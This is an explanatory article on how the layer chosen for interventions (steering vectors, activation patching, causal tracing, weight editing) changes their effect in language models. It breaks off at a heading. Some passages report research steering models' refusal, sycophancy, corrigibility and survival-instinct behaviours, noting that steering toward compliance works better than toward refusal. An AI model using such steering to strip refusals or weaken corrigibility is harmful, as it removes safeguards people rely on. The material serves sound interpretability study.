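# Why the effect of an intervention on a language model depends on the layer where it is applied

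## Layers, the residual stream and four ways to read or change them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all of today's models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of similar steps called layers. Each layer passes a set of numbers to the next, and anyone with access to the model can record or overwrite these numbers while it runs. Researchers do both to find out how a model arrives at an answer, to catch bad behaviour before it shows in the output, and sometimes to change the behaviour without retraining. They have to choose a layer each time, and the choice matters because the same operation can work at one layer, do nothing at another and ruin the output at a third.

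### What a layer does

Given the prompt "The Louvre is in", a competent model answers "Paris". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. These vectors and all the other intermediate numbers that depend on the input are the model's activations. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which are the same for every prompt. Billa (2026) ran most of the experiments in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* on Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model with 26 layers, a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,304 numbers.

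Every token keeps its own vector all the way up the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this vector as a communication channel, the residual stream. A layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

`h_l = h_(l-1) + block_l(h_(l-1))`

Here `h_0` is the token's starting vector, `h_l` is the vector after layer l, and `block_l` is what layer l computes. Each block has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between tokens, so at "in" it can read information from the residual stream at "Louvre". It moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so "in" cannot affect "Louvre". The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately, passing its vector through a much wider set of units and back down to its original size. The survey *Understanding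 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes information routing mostly to attention, and feature transformation and factual recall often to the MLPs.

After the last layer, L, the model rescales the vector at the final token and multiplies it by an output matrix, `W_U`:

`logits = W_U · norm(h_L)`

This yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model is right, "Paris" has the highest probability.

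Papers number layers differently. Barez and colleagues write `h_l` for the state that leaves layer l, whereas Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, use the same index for the state that enters it, so "layer 12" can refer to the state before or after that layer. Models also have different numbers of layers, so relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, gives a rough common scale. Layer 13 is at a relative depth of 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and 0.81 in OLMo-2-1B, which has 16.

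### How a change reaches the output

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers. According to Elhage and colleagues, information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it by writing the negative of what it read.

Now add some vector d to the stream at the final token, just after layer l. Every later layer reads an altered input and so may produce an altered output. Write `h'` for the states in the altered run and subtract the original run from it:

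`change in h_L = d + sum over k from l+1 to L of [ block_k(h'_(k-1)) − block_k(h_(k-1)) ]`

The first term is the direct route, in which the stream carries d to the top unaltered, whatever the later layers do. The sum is the indirect route, which is everything that later layers compute differently because d is present. The equation is exact, but only the sum is hard to work out, because the blocks are not linear and a change in one feeds into the next.

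The arithmetic is easier to follow if the stream holds one number instead of 2,304. Suppose that number is 3 after layer 1, and layer 2, the last layer, adds half of whatever it reads, giving 4.5. If we add 1 after layer 1, layer 2 reads 4 and adds 2, giving 6. The stream carried 1 of the 1.5 increase directly, and layer 2 contributed the other 0.5. If layer 2 instead subtracted whatever it read, the final number would be 0 in both runs, and the added 1 would have no effect on it.

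This balance depends on the layer where the vector is added. A vector added after the last layer has only the direct route, so it must already point in the direction that the output matrix uses for "Paris". A vector added early can take a quite different form, provided that later layers convert it into something the output matrix responds to. However, many more layers then process it, and any of them may amplify it, cancel it or compute something unintended from it.

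The choice of token matters just as much. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the final token, "in", so a change at "Louvre" can affect the prediction only if attention in a later layer carries it to "in". A change made at "Louvre" after the last layer therefore cannot affect the next word, however large it is.

### Reading a layer: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the activations at one layer. For the running example, a researcher could collect prompts about many landmarks, label each by whether its answer is Paris, record `h_l` at the final token and fit

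`predicted label = softmax(W_p · h_l + b)`

on part of the data, testing it on the rest. The weights `W_p` and `b` belong to the probe, and each layer gets a probe of its own. The purpose is to find out whether the property is recoverable from this layer. High accuracy does not show that the model makes any use of it: the information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may ignore it. There is a further worry, that a classifier with thousands of inputs can fit almost anything. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as well and reporting how much better it does on the real ones.

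The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to a middle layer:

`logits_l = W_U · norm(h_l)`

The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers, leaving only the direct route in the sum above. Researchers use it to see which words already rank highly at a layer. For example, "Paris" might rank low throughout the first half of the model and reach the top near the end. But a low rank for "Paris" at layer 10 is weak evidence that layer 10 lacks the answer, because a middle layer may hold it in a form that the output matrix does not decode. Barez and colleagues describe two methods that address this problem. The tuned lens learns a separate translation into the output format for each layer. The Jacobian lens uses the average effect of small changes at a layer on the final layer, so it also includes the indirect route, at least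 for small changes.

### Changing a layer: steering, patching and weight edits

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The usual recipe for the vector is a difference of means, the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it:

`v_l = mean(h_l on prompts answered "Paris") − mean(h_l on prompts answered otherwise)`

`h_l becomes h_l + α · v_l`

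The number α sets the strength. A researcher then runs the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". This tests whether a push in this direction at this layer is enough to produce the behaviour. If it is, the direction has some causal influence. However, the model may not normally use this direction to produce "Paris", since a vector can also work through pathways that ordinary text does not activate.

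Activation patching avoids made-up vectors by copying an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the procedure with the same two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activation at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the activation at the same place with the saved one, and measure how far "Paris" rises.

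A large rise means that the copied activation is sufficient to produce the Louvre's answer. Copying the other way, from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. For instance, if either of two components can supply the answer, restoring one is enough to produce it, but removing one doesn't change the answer.

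The result of patching also depends heavily on how much one copies. If the prompts have the same number of tokens and one copies the whole stream at every token, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the Louvre run. The output is then "Paris" with the original probability, whichever layer one patches. Patching can therefore pick out a place only when researchers copy part of the state, such as one token's stream or one sublayer's output. Comparing methods, Zhang and colleagues rate the causal evidence from such interventions as strong and the evidence from probes as weak. Patching takes more computation than probing, however, because it needs a separate run for every place tested.

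A variant from 2022 goes by the name of causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a single prompt and corrupted it by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject ("Louvre", in the running example), which usually destroys the answer. They then restored the clean activation at one place at a time:

`effect = P("Paris" with noise and one clean activation restored) − P("Paris" with noise)`

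Weight editing leaves the activations alone and changes a few of the weights, so the effect lasts for every later prompt. In the same paper Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which treats the second matrix of an MLP, `W`, as a memory. Given a key, the pattern of activity at the last token of a subject's name, the matrix returns a value, which the layer adds to the stream. To move the Louvre to Rome, one records the key `k*` for "Louvre", searches for a value `v*` that makes the model answer "Rome", and replaces the matrix with

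`W_new = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ scaled so that W_new · k* = v*`

where `C` summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and serves to limit the damage to other memories. Their own illustration moved Seattle's Space Needle to Paris. Multiplying the formula out shows how close such an edit is to steering: for any key k, the new matrix returns the old value plus the fixed vector `Λ` times a number that depends on how far k resembles `k*`. So the edit amounts to a steering vector that switches on when the Louvre comes up. The test is whether changing this layer's weights can replace the fact, carry over to paraphrases and leave other landmarks where they are. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score the first part as the share of the possible gain that the edit achieves:

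`rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)`

with P the probability of the new answer. An edit that takes "Rome" from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875.

### Depth curves

A depth curve plots any of these measurements, repeated at every layer, against the layer. It might show probe accuracy, the rise in "Paris" under steering, the effect of a patch or the rewrite score. People usually call the layer at the peak the best layer. Five things need to match before they compare the peaks of two curves. Otherwise, the difference between the curves may come from the set-up.

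- The direction. A difference-of-means vector from layer 8 is generally not the same vector as one from layer 20. A curve that recomputes the vector at each layer mixes the quality of the vector with the response of the layer. Using one vector everywhere removes that confusion but may insert a direction that has no meaning at most depths.
- The relative dose, which is the size of the added vector divided by the size of the activation it joins. A vector of length 10 is a dose of 0.2 where the activation has length 50 and of 0.05 where it has length 200. Layers rescale their input before using it, so the ratio counts for more than the raw length, and since activations tend to grow with depth, a constant α usually means a shrinking dose.
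- The token position. Intervening at "Louvre" and intervening at "in" can give peaks at quite different depths in the same model, for the reason already given: a change at "Louvre" is useless once attention has stopped fetching from there.
- The number of layers changed at once. In causal tracing, researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together. Hase and colleagues use a window of five by default, so their point for layer 15 covers layers 13 to 17, and a steering curve that changes one layer at a time is not directly comparable.
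- The outcome. The probability of the next word, the choice among the options of a multiple-choice question and the content of a paragraph of free text are different things to measure. A vector may lift "Paris" for one token and leave the following sentence incoherent. The starting point matters too: where the target word already has a probability of 0.4, no vector can add more than 0.6.

Few published curves match on all five, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between them is real. Some of it clearly is, because two studies each found a disagreement within a single model. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa could train a probe to more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the target word. Hase and colleagues found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact barely predicts which layer is best to edit.

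There are two possible explanations for why four methods, applied to one model and one kind of fact, point to different layers. The methods may measure separate things, in which case their best layers need not agree. For example, a layer can contain an answer that no later layer reads, and an edit can supply a new answer at a layer that never held the old one. Alternatively, the differences may come largely from the later layers, through what could be called downstream gain, the amount by which the output changes per unit of change at a given layer. Gain would affect every method that changes the model, but not probes, because they only read the layer they are applied to.

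## Steering experiments: where an added vector changes behaviour

The simplest way to look for downstream gain is to steer the model by adding a vector to the residual stream at one layer, measure how far the output moves, and repeat at the next layer. The usual method, contrastive activation addition, computes the difference-of-means vector from matched pairs. Each pair has the same question with two opposite answers, such as one that refuses a request and one that complies. The researcher computes a separate vector for each layer and adds it only at that layer.

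### Sweeps over the layers

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the earlier sweeps, described in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters at each layer in turn and recorded how often the model chose the refusing answer out of two. The effect was largest about 40% of the way through the layers. Steering towards compliance worked better than steering towards refusal, perhaps because chat training had already moved the models most of the way to refusing.

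The peak effect shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues fitted the curve

`peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42 · billions of parameters)`

which comes to 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. A curve with three constants can hardly fail to fit three models, so it says little about a fourth. They suggest that the extra computation in a larger model drowns out the vector. A smaller relative dose would look just the same, though, and they made no correction for the size of the activations.

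Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer*, ran a wider sweep, on four models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. It covers seven behaviours, among them refusal, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). For each model and behaviour the search went as follows:

1. Add each layer's vector with a coefficient of +1 and then of −1, and note the gap between the two runs in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.
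2. Take the nine layers around the widest gap and try nine coefficients on each, from −2 to 2.
3. Choose the layer where the best upward shift and the best downward shift add up to the most.

For Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which have 32 layers each, the best layers lie at relative depths of 0.35 to 0.52. Layer 13, counting from 0, was best in 15 of their 21 cases. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the best layers were 17 to 19, at relative depths of 0.63 to 0.70. Raj reports this difference without explaining it, and four models are too few to tell whether it comes from the architecture or the training. Within a model, the best layer varies less between behaviours. In Llama 3.1 it ranges from 12, for preferring an immediate reward, to 16, for sycophancy. In Mistral it is 15 for the survival instinct and 13 for all other behaviours.

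For refusal in the 7B Llama 2 model, Raj's search gives layer 13, almost exactly where Ali and colleagues found their peak. Both studies used the same model and recipe, so the match is a replication more than new evidence about other models. Raj also tested random vectors of the same length at the chosen layers. They changed the answers by almost nothing on average, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

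These are the best layers for shifting a choice between two answers. Raj then had the steered models write freely, and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the text from 0 to 4. Sycophancy shifted as intended, scoring 1.35 with the negative vector, 2.29 with no vector and 2.77 with the positive one. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with either vector. The best layer for steering multiple-choice answers may therefore be of little use for steering the same behaviour in free text. Raj did not repeat the layer search on free text, so it is unclear whether another layer would have worked better.

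Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report a larger spread in the best layer between tasks. They measured curvature, which is how abruptly the output reacts to small changes in the steering vector in each direction. Tiny changes along sharp directions cause large swings that differ from prompt to prompt, while the response along flat directions is small and steady. They kept only the flat part of each contrastive vector, rescaled it to the original length and counted how often it moved the first word of the reply the wrong way. They defined the best layer as the one where this happened least. For positive sentiment, that was layer 21 in Qwen2.5, 16 in Llama 3.1 and 15 in Mistral. For respectful replies to provocation, it was layer 10, 20 and 21 respectively.

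However, they tried only three layers for each task and model, and the choice of layers varied. The table shows their results alongside Raj's for the two behaviours both studies cover.

| Model and behaviour | Best layer in Raj's sweep | Best of three (flat part only) | The three layers tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 18 | 20 | 10, 16, 20 |
| Qwen2.5, sycophancy | 18 | 14 | 10, 14, 16 |
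| Llama 3.1, refusal | 13 | 10 | 10, 16, 20 |
| Llama 3.1, sycophancy | 16 | 14 | 10, 14, 16 |
| Mistral, refusal | 13 | 8 | 8, 10, 12 |
| Mistral, sycophancy | 13 | 19 | 19, 20, 21 |

In five of the six rows, Raj's layer was not among the candidate layers. The jump in Mistral from layer 8 for refusal to layer 19 for sycophancy was bound to be large because the two sets of candidates do not overlap. Even at layer 20, the best candidate for refusal in Qwen2.5, the vector pushed the wrong way 71% of the time. It seems well supported that the best layer shifts by a few places from one behaviour to another, but the larger shifts could easily result from the choice of candidates.

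### Why the same vector is a smaller push later on

All of these sweeps compare coefficients across layers, although a constant coefficient usually means a shrinking relative dose, because activations tend to grow with depth. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, explain why they grow in most current transformers, which are of the pre-norm type: each sublayer rescales its own input, but nothing rescales the stream itself. If h is the stream and u is what a layer adds, then

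`|h + u|² = |h|² + 2 h·u + |u|²`

The length increases unless u points against h strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last, which is unlikely to keep happening layer after layer in a space with thousands of dimensions. Updates at right angles to the stream also lengthen it, since the middle term is then zero. For example, 25 updates of length 10 add up to a vector of length 50 if they are all at right angles to one another, and 250 if they all point the same way.

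Doubling the whole stream would leave a layer's output about the same, but as the stream grows, anything of a fixed size makes up a smaller part of the layer's input. Figliolia and Millidge argue that this is one reason the updates of late layers often contribute so little. The same reasoning applies to a steering vector.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, give activation sizes that make the effect easy to work out. In Gemma-2-2B the activation has a length of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. Suppose we add a vector of length 15, at right angles to the activation, at one layer or the other:

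- At layer 22 the relative dose is 15/75 = 0.20. The sum has a length of √(75² + 15²) ≈ 76.5. Once the next layer has rescaled it to length 1, the part along the added vector is 15/76.5 ≈ 0.196.
- At layer 24 the relative dose is 15/188 ≈ 0.08. The sum has a length of about 188.6, and the part along the added vector is 15/188.6 ≈ 0.080.

So the vector is less than half as strong relative to the stream when it is added at layer 22, and matching the earlier relative strength there would take a vector of length 37.6. The direct route to the output does not explain the difference, since the stream carries the same vector of length 15 to the final layer in both cases. The difference arises because the later vector skips the layers where a length of 15 was still large relative to the stream. A sweep that used one constant vector length would therefore tend to favour early layers, even if every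 layer responded equally well to a vector of the same relative strength.

Contrastive sweeps suffer less from this. Each layer's vector is a difference between activations at that layer, so it will often get longer as they do. Raj stretches or shrinks the seven behaviour vectors at a layer to their average length, which gives

`relative dose = |α| · m_l / r_l`

where `m_l` is that average length at layer l and `r_l` is the average length of the activations there. If the two grew in step, a coefficient of 1 would be the same dose at every layer. Nothing guarantees that they do.

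Scaling the coefficient to the activation, the obvious remedy, can make the added vector too strong. Khan and colleagues steered with features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a few directions out of many thousands, ideally ones with a recognisable meaning. For each feature linked to refusal, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They used the same list of coefficients at every layer, and they report that the strength of the intervention at each coefficient scales with the length of the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, 12 of 100 features never produced the ten-point rise at layer 20, and 27 never did at layer 22. At layer 24 the model's text became incoherent over so much of the coefficient range that they left this layer out of their main analysis.

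Khan and colleagues attribute the broken text at layer 24 to the larger scale there, which made the same coefficients about 2.5 times as strong as at layer 22. But if they scaled by 188 at layer 24 and by 75 at layer 22, the doses were equal relative to the activations. In that case, the same relative dose left usable text at layer 22 but broke it at layer 24, so relative dose does not capture everything that matters. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that a few very large coordinates make up most of the activation's length, so a vector scaled to the full length overwhelms the other coordinates. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, the deep layer they tried failed in the opposite way. There, 46 of 100 features never reached the threshold at layer 36 of 42, compared with 2 of 75 at layer 20.

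This problem affects the sweeps by Ali and colleagues and by Azizi and colleagues, which did not equalise the relative dose between layers. Raj did not equalise it either when choosing the layers. Trying several strengths at each layer reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the strongest coefficient was 2 at every layer. In a separate experiment, Raj held the relative dose at 0.20 at seven depths between 0.25 and 0.75, steered one behaviour at a time and measured the other six. The average absolute shift was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths.

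In a 32-layer model, a depth of 0.42 is layer 13, which was usually the best layer in the main sweep. This agreement makes it unlikely that the peak in the middle is only an artefact of dose. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiment measured side effects on other behaviours, and the average includes Qwen2.5, whose best layers are later.

Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage increased with the relative dose (a rank correlation of 0.82 over 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction). Raj chose the layers by their effect on behaviour alone and considered damage only when picking the coefficient, so a different layer might have achieved a similar shift with less damage.

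### Vectors trained one layer at a time

Even with equal doses, a contrastive sweep mixes each layer's response with the quality of its vector. To separate the two, one can freeze the model and train a vector at a single layer, starting from zeros, so that an optimiser finds the vector that works best there. The optimiser also sets the vector's length, so there is no coefficient to choose.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, did this for mathematics. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training adjusts the vector to make correct answers more frequent. Every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and of Llama-3.1-8B got a vector of its own, trained in a separate run. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

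| What they trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| A vector at layer 0 | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| A vector at the best layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| A vector at the last layer but one | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| A vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vectors at all layers together | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All the model's weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen, every layer from 0 to 22 scores between 35.1 and 40.1. In Llama, every layer except the last scores between 20.1 and 24.7. Both curves rise slightly around the middle layers, but neither shows the narrow bands seen in the contrastive sweeps. Adding a single vector at layer 0 of Qwen achieves about 70% of the gain from retraining all the weights. Steering at early layers can evidently work well with the right vector, although Billa's steering of Gemma-2-2B had no effect there.

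These results are only roughly comparable with the contrastive sweeps, because solving a problem over many sentences is a different task from picking one of two answers. Still, the flat curves suggest that the contrastive peaks partly reflect where averaging produces a good vector, not only where the model responds most to an added vector.

Some of the improvement in mathematics can be had without a vector. The scores in the table come from sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. Always taking the most likely word instead raises the untouched Qwen model's score from 14.3 to 24.8. With this method, the vectors at layers 0 to 22 score between 36.5 and 43.9, so the curve is still fairly flat, but the last layer's score of 38.7 is now within that range. In Llama, the last layer's vector adds almost nothing with this method, scoring 21.6 against 21.5 for the untouched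 model. The size of the drop at the last layer therefore depends on the model and on how the words are picked.

Qwen's curve also has a dip. With sampling, vectors at layers 23 and 24 reach only about 21, while a vector at layer 25 reaches 38.2. Sinii and colleagues trained more vectors at intermediate points and traced the drop to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A vector placed just after that step did about as well as one at the end of layer 25. A dip in a depth curve can therefore come from a single component, even if the surrounding layers don't represent anything different.

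Vectors trained at most layers work about equally well, but an early vector does not turn into the later ones as its effect passes through the model. Sinii and colleagues tracked the change that each vector causes and compared its direction at later layers with the vector trained there. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for right angles. In Qwen, the change that starts at layer 14 has a similarity of 0.53 with the vector of layer 15, 0.23 with that of layer 17 and 0.11 with that of layer 20. The directions overlap between neighbouring layers but are nearly orthogonal over longer distances.

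Sinii and colleagues take this to mean that different layers rely on different mechanisms. The angles alone don't show this, because two orthogonal vectors can have the same effect on the output. To address this, they retrained the vectors at layers 14 and 15, keeping each new vector orthogonal to the old one. Neither new vector did as well as the one it replaced.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained a succession of vectors, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and applied each at several layers at once. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 67.5% on a set of science questions with the first vector and 62.0% with the eighth, so many directions are usable, although the later ones work somewhat less well. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors added at layers 0 to 26 of Qwen start out different but share much of their effect on the output.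 By the top of the model, the average changes they cause point in similar directions, with similarities of at least 0.75.

### What a vector can do near the output

The last layer of Qwen is the exception, because the change its vector makes to the final state has a similarity of only about 0.21 with the changes from the other layers. This vector is also the easiest to interpret, since no layer comes after it. Sinii and colleagues multiplied the last-layer vector by the model's output matrix, just as the logit lens does with an activation, to find the highest-scoring words. In Qwen, the top word was "To". In Llama, the match with any single word was weaker, and the top words were variants of "Step" and "final".

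If we leave out the final rescaling, the arithmetic of such a vector is simple. It adds a fixed number b to each word's logit, wherever in the text the model happens to be:

`new probability of a word ∝ old probability · e^b`

If b is 2 for "To" and 0 for every other token, the odds of "To" rise by a factor of 7.4 at every position. At the start of an answer, its probability might rise from 0.1 to 0.45. In the middle of a calculation, it might rise from 0.0001 to about 0.0007, which is a negligible change. This matches the measurements, in which the probabilities changed mainly at the first word of the answer.

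To test whether that word explains the improvement, Sinii and colleagues started the answer with "To" and added no vector. Qwen's score rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. Much of the benefit of steering at this layer therefore comes from the choice of opening word.

With one more layer after it, the vector for the second-to-last layer does more. In Qwen, this vector also favours "To", but it makes words about the process more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", along with the line breaks and comment signs that introduce code. When Sinii and colleagues inserted it after the last layer's attention, so that only the MLP and the output matrix could respond to it, it kept more than half of its gain. Most of the effect therefore does not depend on changing how the model moves information between words.

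Cai and colleagues studied why fixed vectors weaken near the output, using models from 2025. They trained each vector to make the model imitate a copy of itself that had already gone through reinforcement learning. At a range of depths, they compared a fixed vector with two more flexible changes to the same layer. One retrained all of the layer's weights, and the other added a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of extra weights whose contribution depends on the input. The flexible changes worked at every depth they tried. The fixed vector worked at low and middle layers but got worse towards the output, where it soon stopped improving noticeably with more training. The gradients, which tell the optimiser how to adjust the vector, were about as large at high layers as at low ones, so a weak training signal is not enough to explain the difference.

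They then let the strength of the vector vary from token to token:

`h becomes h + b · σ(a · h)`

Here `b` is still a single direction and `a` is a second learned vector. The function σ turns the match between `a` and the current activation into a gate between 0 and 1. This is similar to the switch in a ROME edit, which turns on when the edited subject appears. Gating improved the result at all four of the high layers tested. A control with the same number of trainable parameters but a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement, so the benefit came from making the strength depend on the input, not merely from the extra parameters. Using sixteen gated directions instead of one brought the result even closer to that of retraining.

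At low and middle layers, the gates took values across the whole range from 0 to 1, while at high layers they were mostly almost shut or fully open. A vector added near the output acts mostly through the direct route, which applies the same push to every word whether it helps or not. When a fixed vector is added lower down, later layers can combine it with whatever else is in the stream, so the same push has different effects in different places. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is why fixed vectors do well at lower layers. Their experiment supports part of this explanation by showing that a fixed vector at a high layer lacks dependence on the input, but it does not show later layers supplying that dependence to a vector added lower down.

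## Patching experiments: which layers carry the information the answer needs

A steering vector comes from outside the run it changes, so a strong effect at some layer does not necessarily mean that the model normally keeps relevant information there. Activation patching copies activations that the model computed on a real prompt into another run, and researchers use it to find which layers and tokens carry the information the answer needs. The best-known plots of patching effect by layer come from the causal tracing experiments of 2022.

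### Tracing facts through GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers, could complete correctly. In the clean run, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0%. In the noised run, with noise on the subject, it fell to 8.5%. The tracing effect is how far the probability rises again once one clean activation is back in place. Dividing it by the loss that the noise caused makes it comparable between facts and models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this version for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right:

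`recovery in % = 100 · (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_clean − P_noised)`

In GPT-2 XL, restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject had its largest effect at layer 15, where it recovered an average of 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost, or 47%. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the final token in the last layers, where the stream already holds the prediction. Their new finding was an equally clear effect in the middle layers, at a token well before the end of the prompt.

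They then restored the outputs of the two sublayers separately. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the final token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, which peaked around layer 32. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the final token.

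Meng and colleagues also tested how much the effect of a restored state depends on later MLPs. They fixed the subject token's MLP outputs to their values from the noised run, so that these MLPs could not respond to the restored state. Restoring one of the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before. Evidently, later MLPs still have to process the state at a low layer, while the state at a higher layer already includes the results of that processing.

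### Why the curve depends on the token

Copying the whole residual stream at every token restores the answer at any layer, so plotting the patch's effect against depth gives a flat line at 100%. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

Patching a single token gives a curve with a shape, but part of that shape reflects when information moves between tokens. Imagine a model with 30 layers in which attention in layer 15, and only there, copies the city from the landmark's name to the final token, "in". We copy activations from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" and look at the answer:

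| What we copy | After layer 5 | After layer 14 | After layer 15 | After layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stream at every token | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The stream at the landmark only | Paris | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| The stream at "in" only | Rome | Rome | Paris | Paris |

Copying the landmark's stream stops affecting the answer after layer 14 because attention has already copied the city from it. The information may still remain in the stream through the last layer, where a probe could read it. In real models, several layers share this transfer, so the curves cross gradually.

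The subject's curve in causal tracing also rises before it falls. The noise corrupts every token of a name like "Space Needle", and restoring only the last token in the earliest layers leaves the others corrupted. Restoring the last token has more effect after attention has gathered information from the rest of the name there. Not all names follow this pattern. For the fact that Microsoft makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token in GPT-2 XL is "Windows", so an average curve for "the last subject token" combines facts whose decisive tokens are at different positions in the name.

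### Questions that take two steps

The movement between tokens is easier to see when a question requires two facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires the model to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. To read a state, they patched it into a second prompt, which lists names with a short description of each, and checked whether the model then described John Lennon. They also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the final token over seven layers at a time, to see at which layers the answer depended on it.

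These are the average layers at which they first detected each step, for questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model | Layers | Lennon readable at "Imagine" | Information passes to the final token | Ono readable at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

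The two other models tested show the same order. The averages leave out the cases where the method failed to find the name, which made up between a quarter and just over half of the cases for Lennon's step. Still, the layer clearly depends on which of the two names one is looking for and at which token, so no single layer "holds the answer" to a question.

The order also suggests that a model could fail by identifying Lennon so late that the remaining layers don't contain the fact about his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions where the model answered correctly about each fact separately but got the combined question wrong. They took a state from a higher layer and inserted it at a lower layer, at the same token of the same prompt, so that the layers in between processed it a second time. In 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers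 produced the right answer.

A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs of layers, and one success was enough, so these figures overstate what any fixed pair would achieve. The pattern of successes is more informative. In Llama 2 13B, moving the state at "Imagine" into a high layer never helped, and the best moves at the final token were from high layers to low ones. A state's usefulness can therefore depend on the layer it is moved into, because only the layers after that one can process it.

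### Facts that need several layers

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Newer work on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B gives a more complicated picture. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. Their example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is":

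1. They copy the state at "Angela Merkel" from some layer into every higher layer, so that it stops developing, and find the lowest layer at which the model still answers "German". In the example this is layer 9.
2. Starting from the input, they pass the state directly to the highest layer that still allows the right answer. The layers in between receive the states from a prompt about Bill Gates, so they cannot help. In the example, the first jump goes to layer 4.
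3. They repeat the search from there, which leads to layer 8, and stop when no further processing is needed.

For most facts, the set of layers ended in the early to middle layers, as in the older tracing results, but it usually contained several layers with gaps between them. When Hochman and colleagues let the search run past the point where the model normally finishes, they found at least one alternative set for most facts, generally deeper and longer than the first. Because of these backups, a kind of self-repair, a layer can contribute to an answer in the normal run without being necessary for it.

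A curve made by restoring one layer at a time can miss layers that work together. If a fact needs the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 8 together, restoring only one of them may have no effect, and a reader of the curve would wrongly conclude that neither layer is involved.

### How the window and the corruption change the curve

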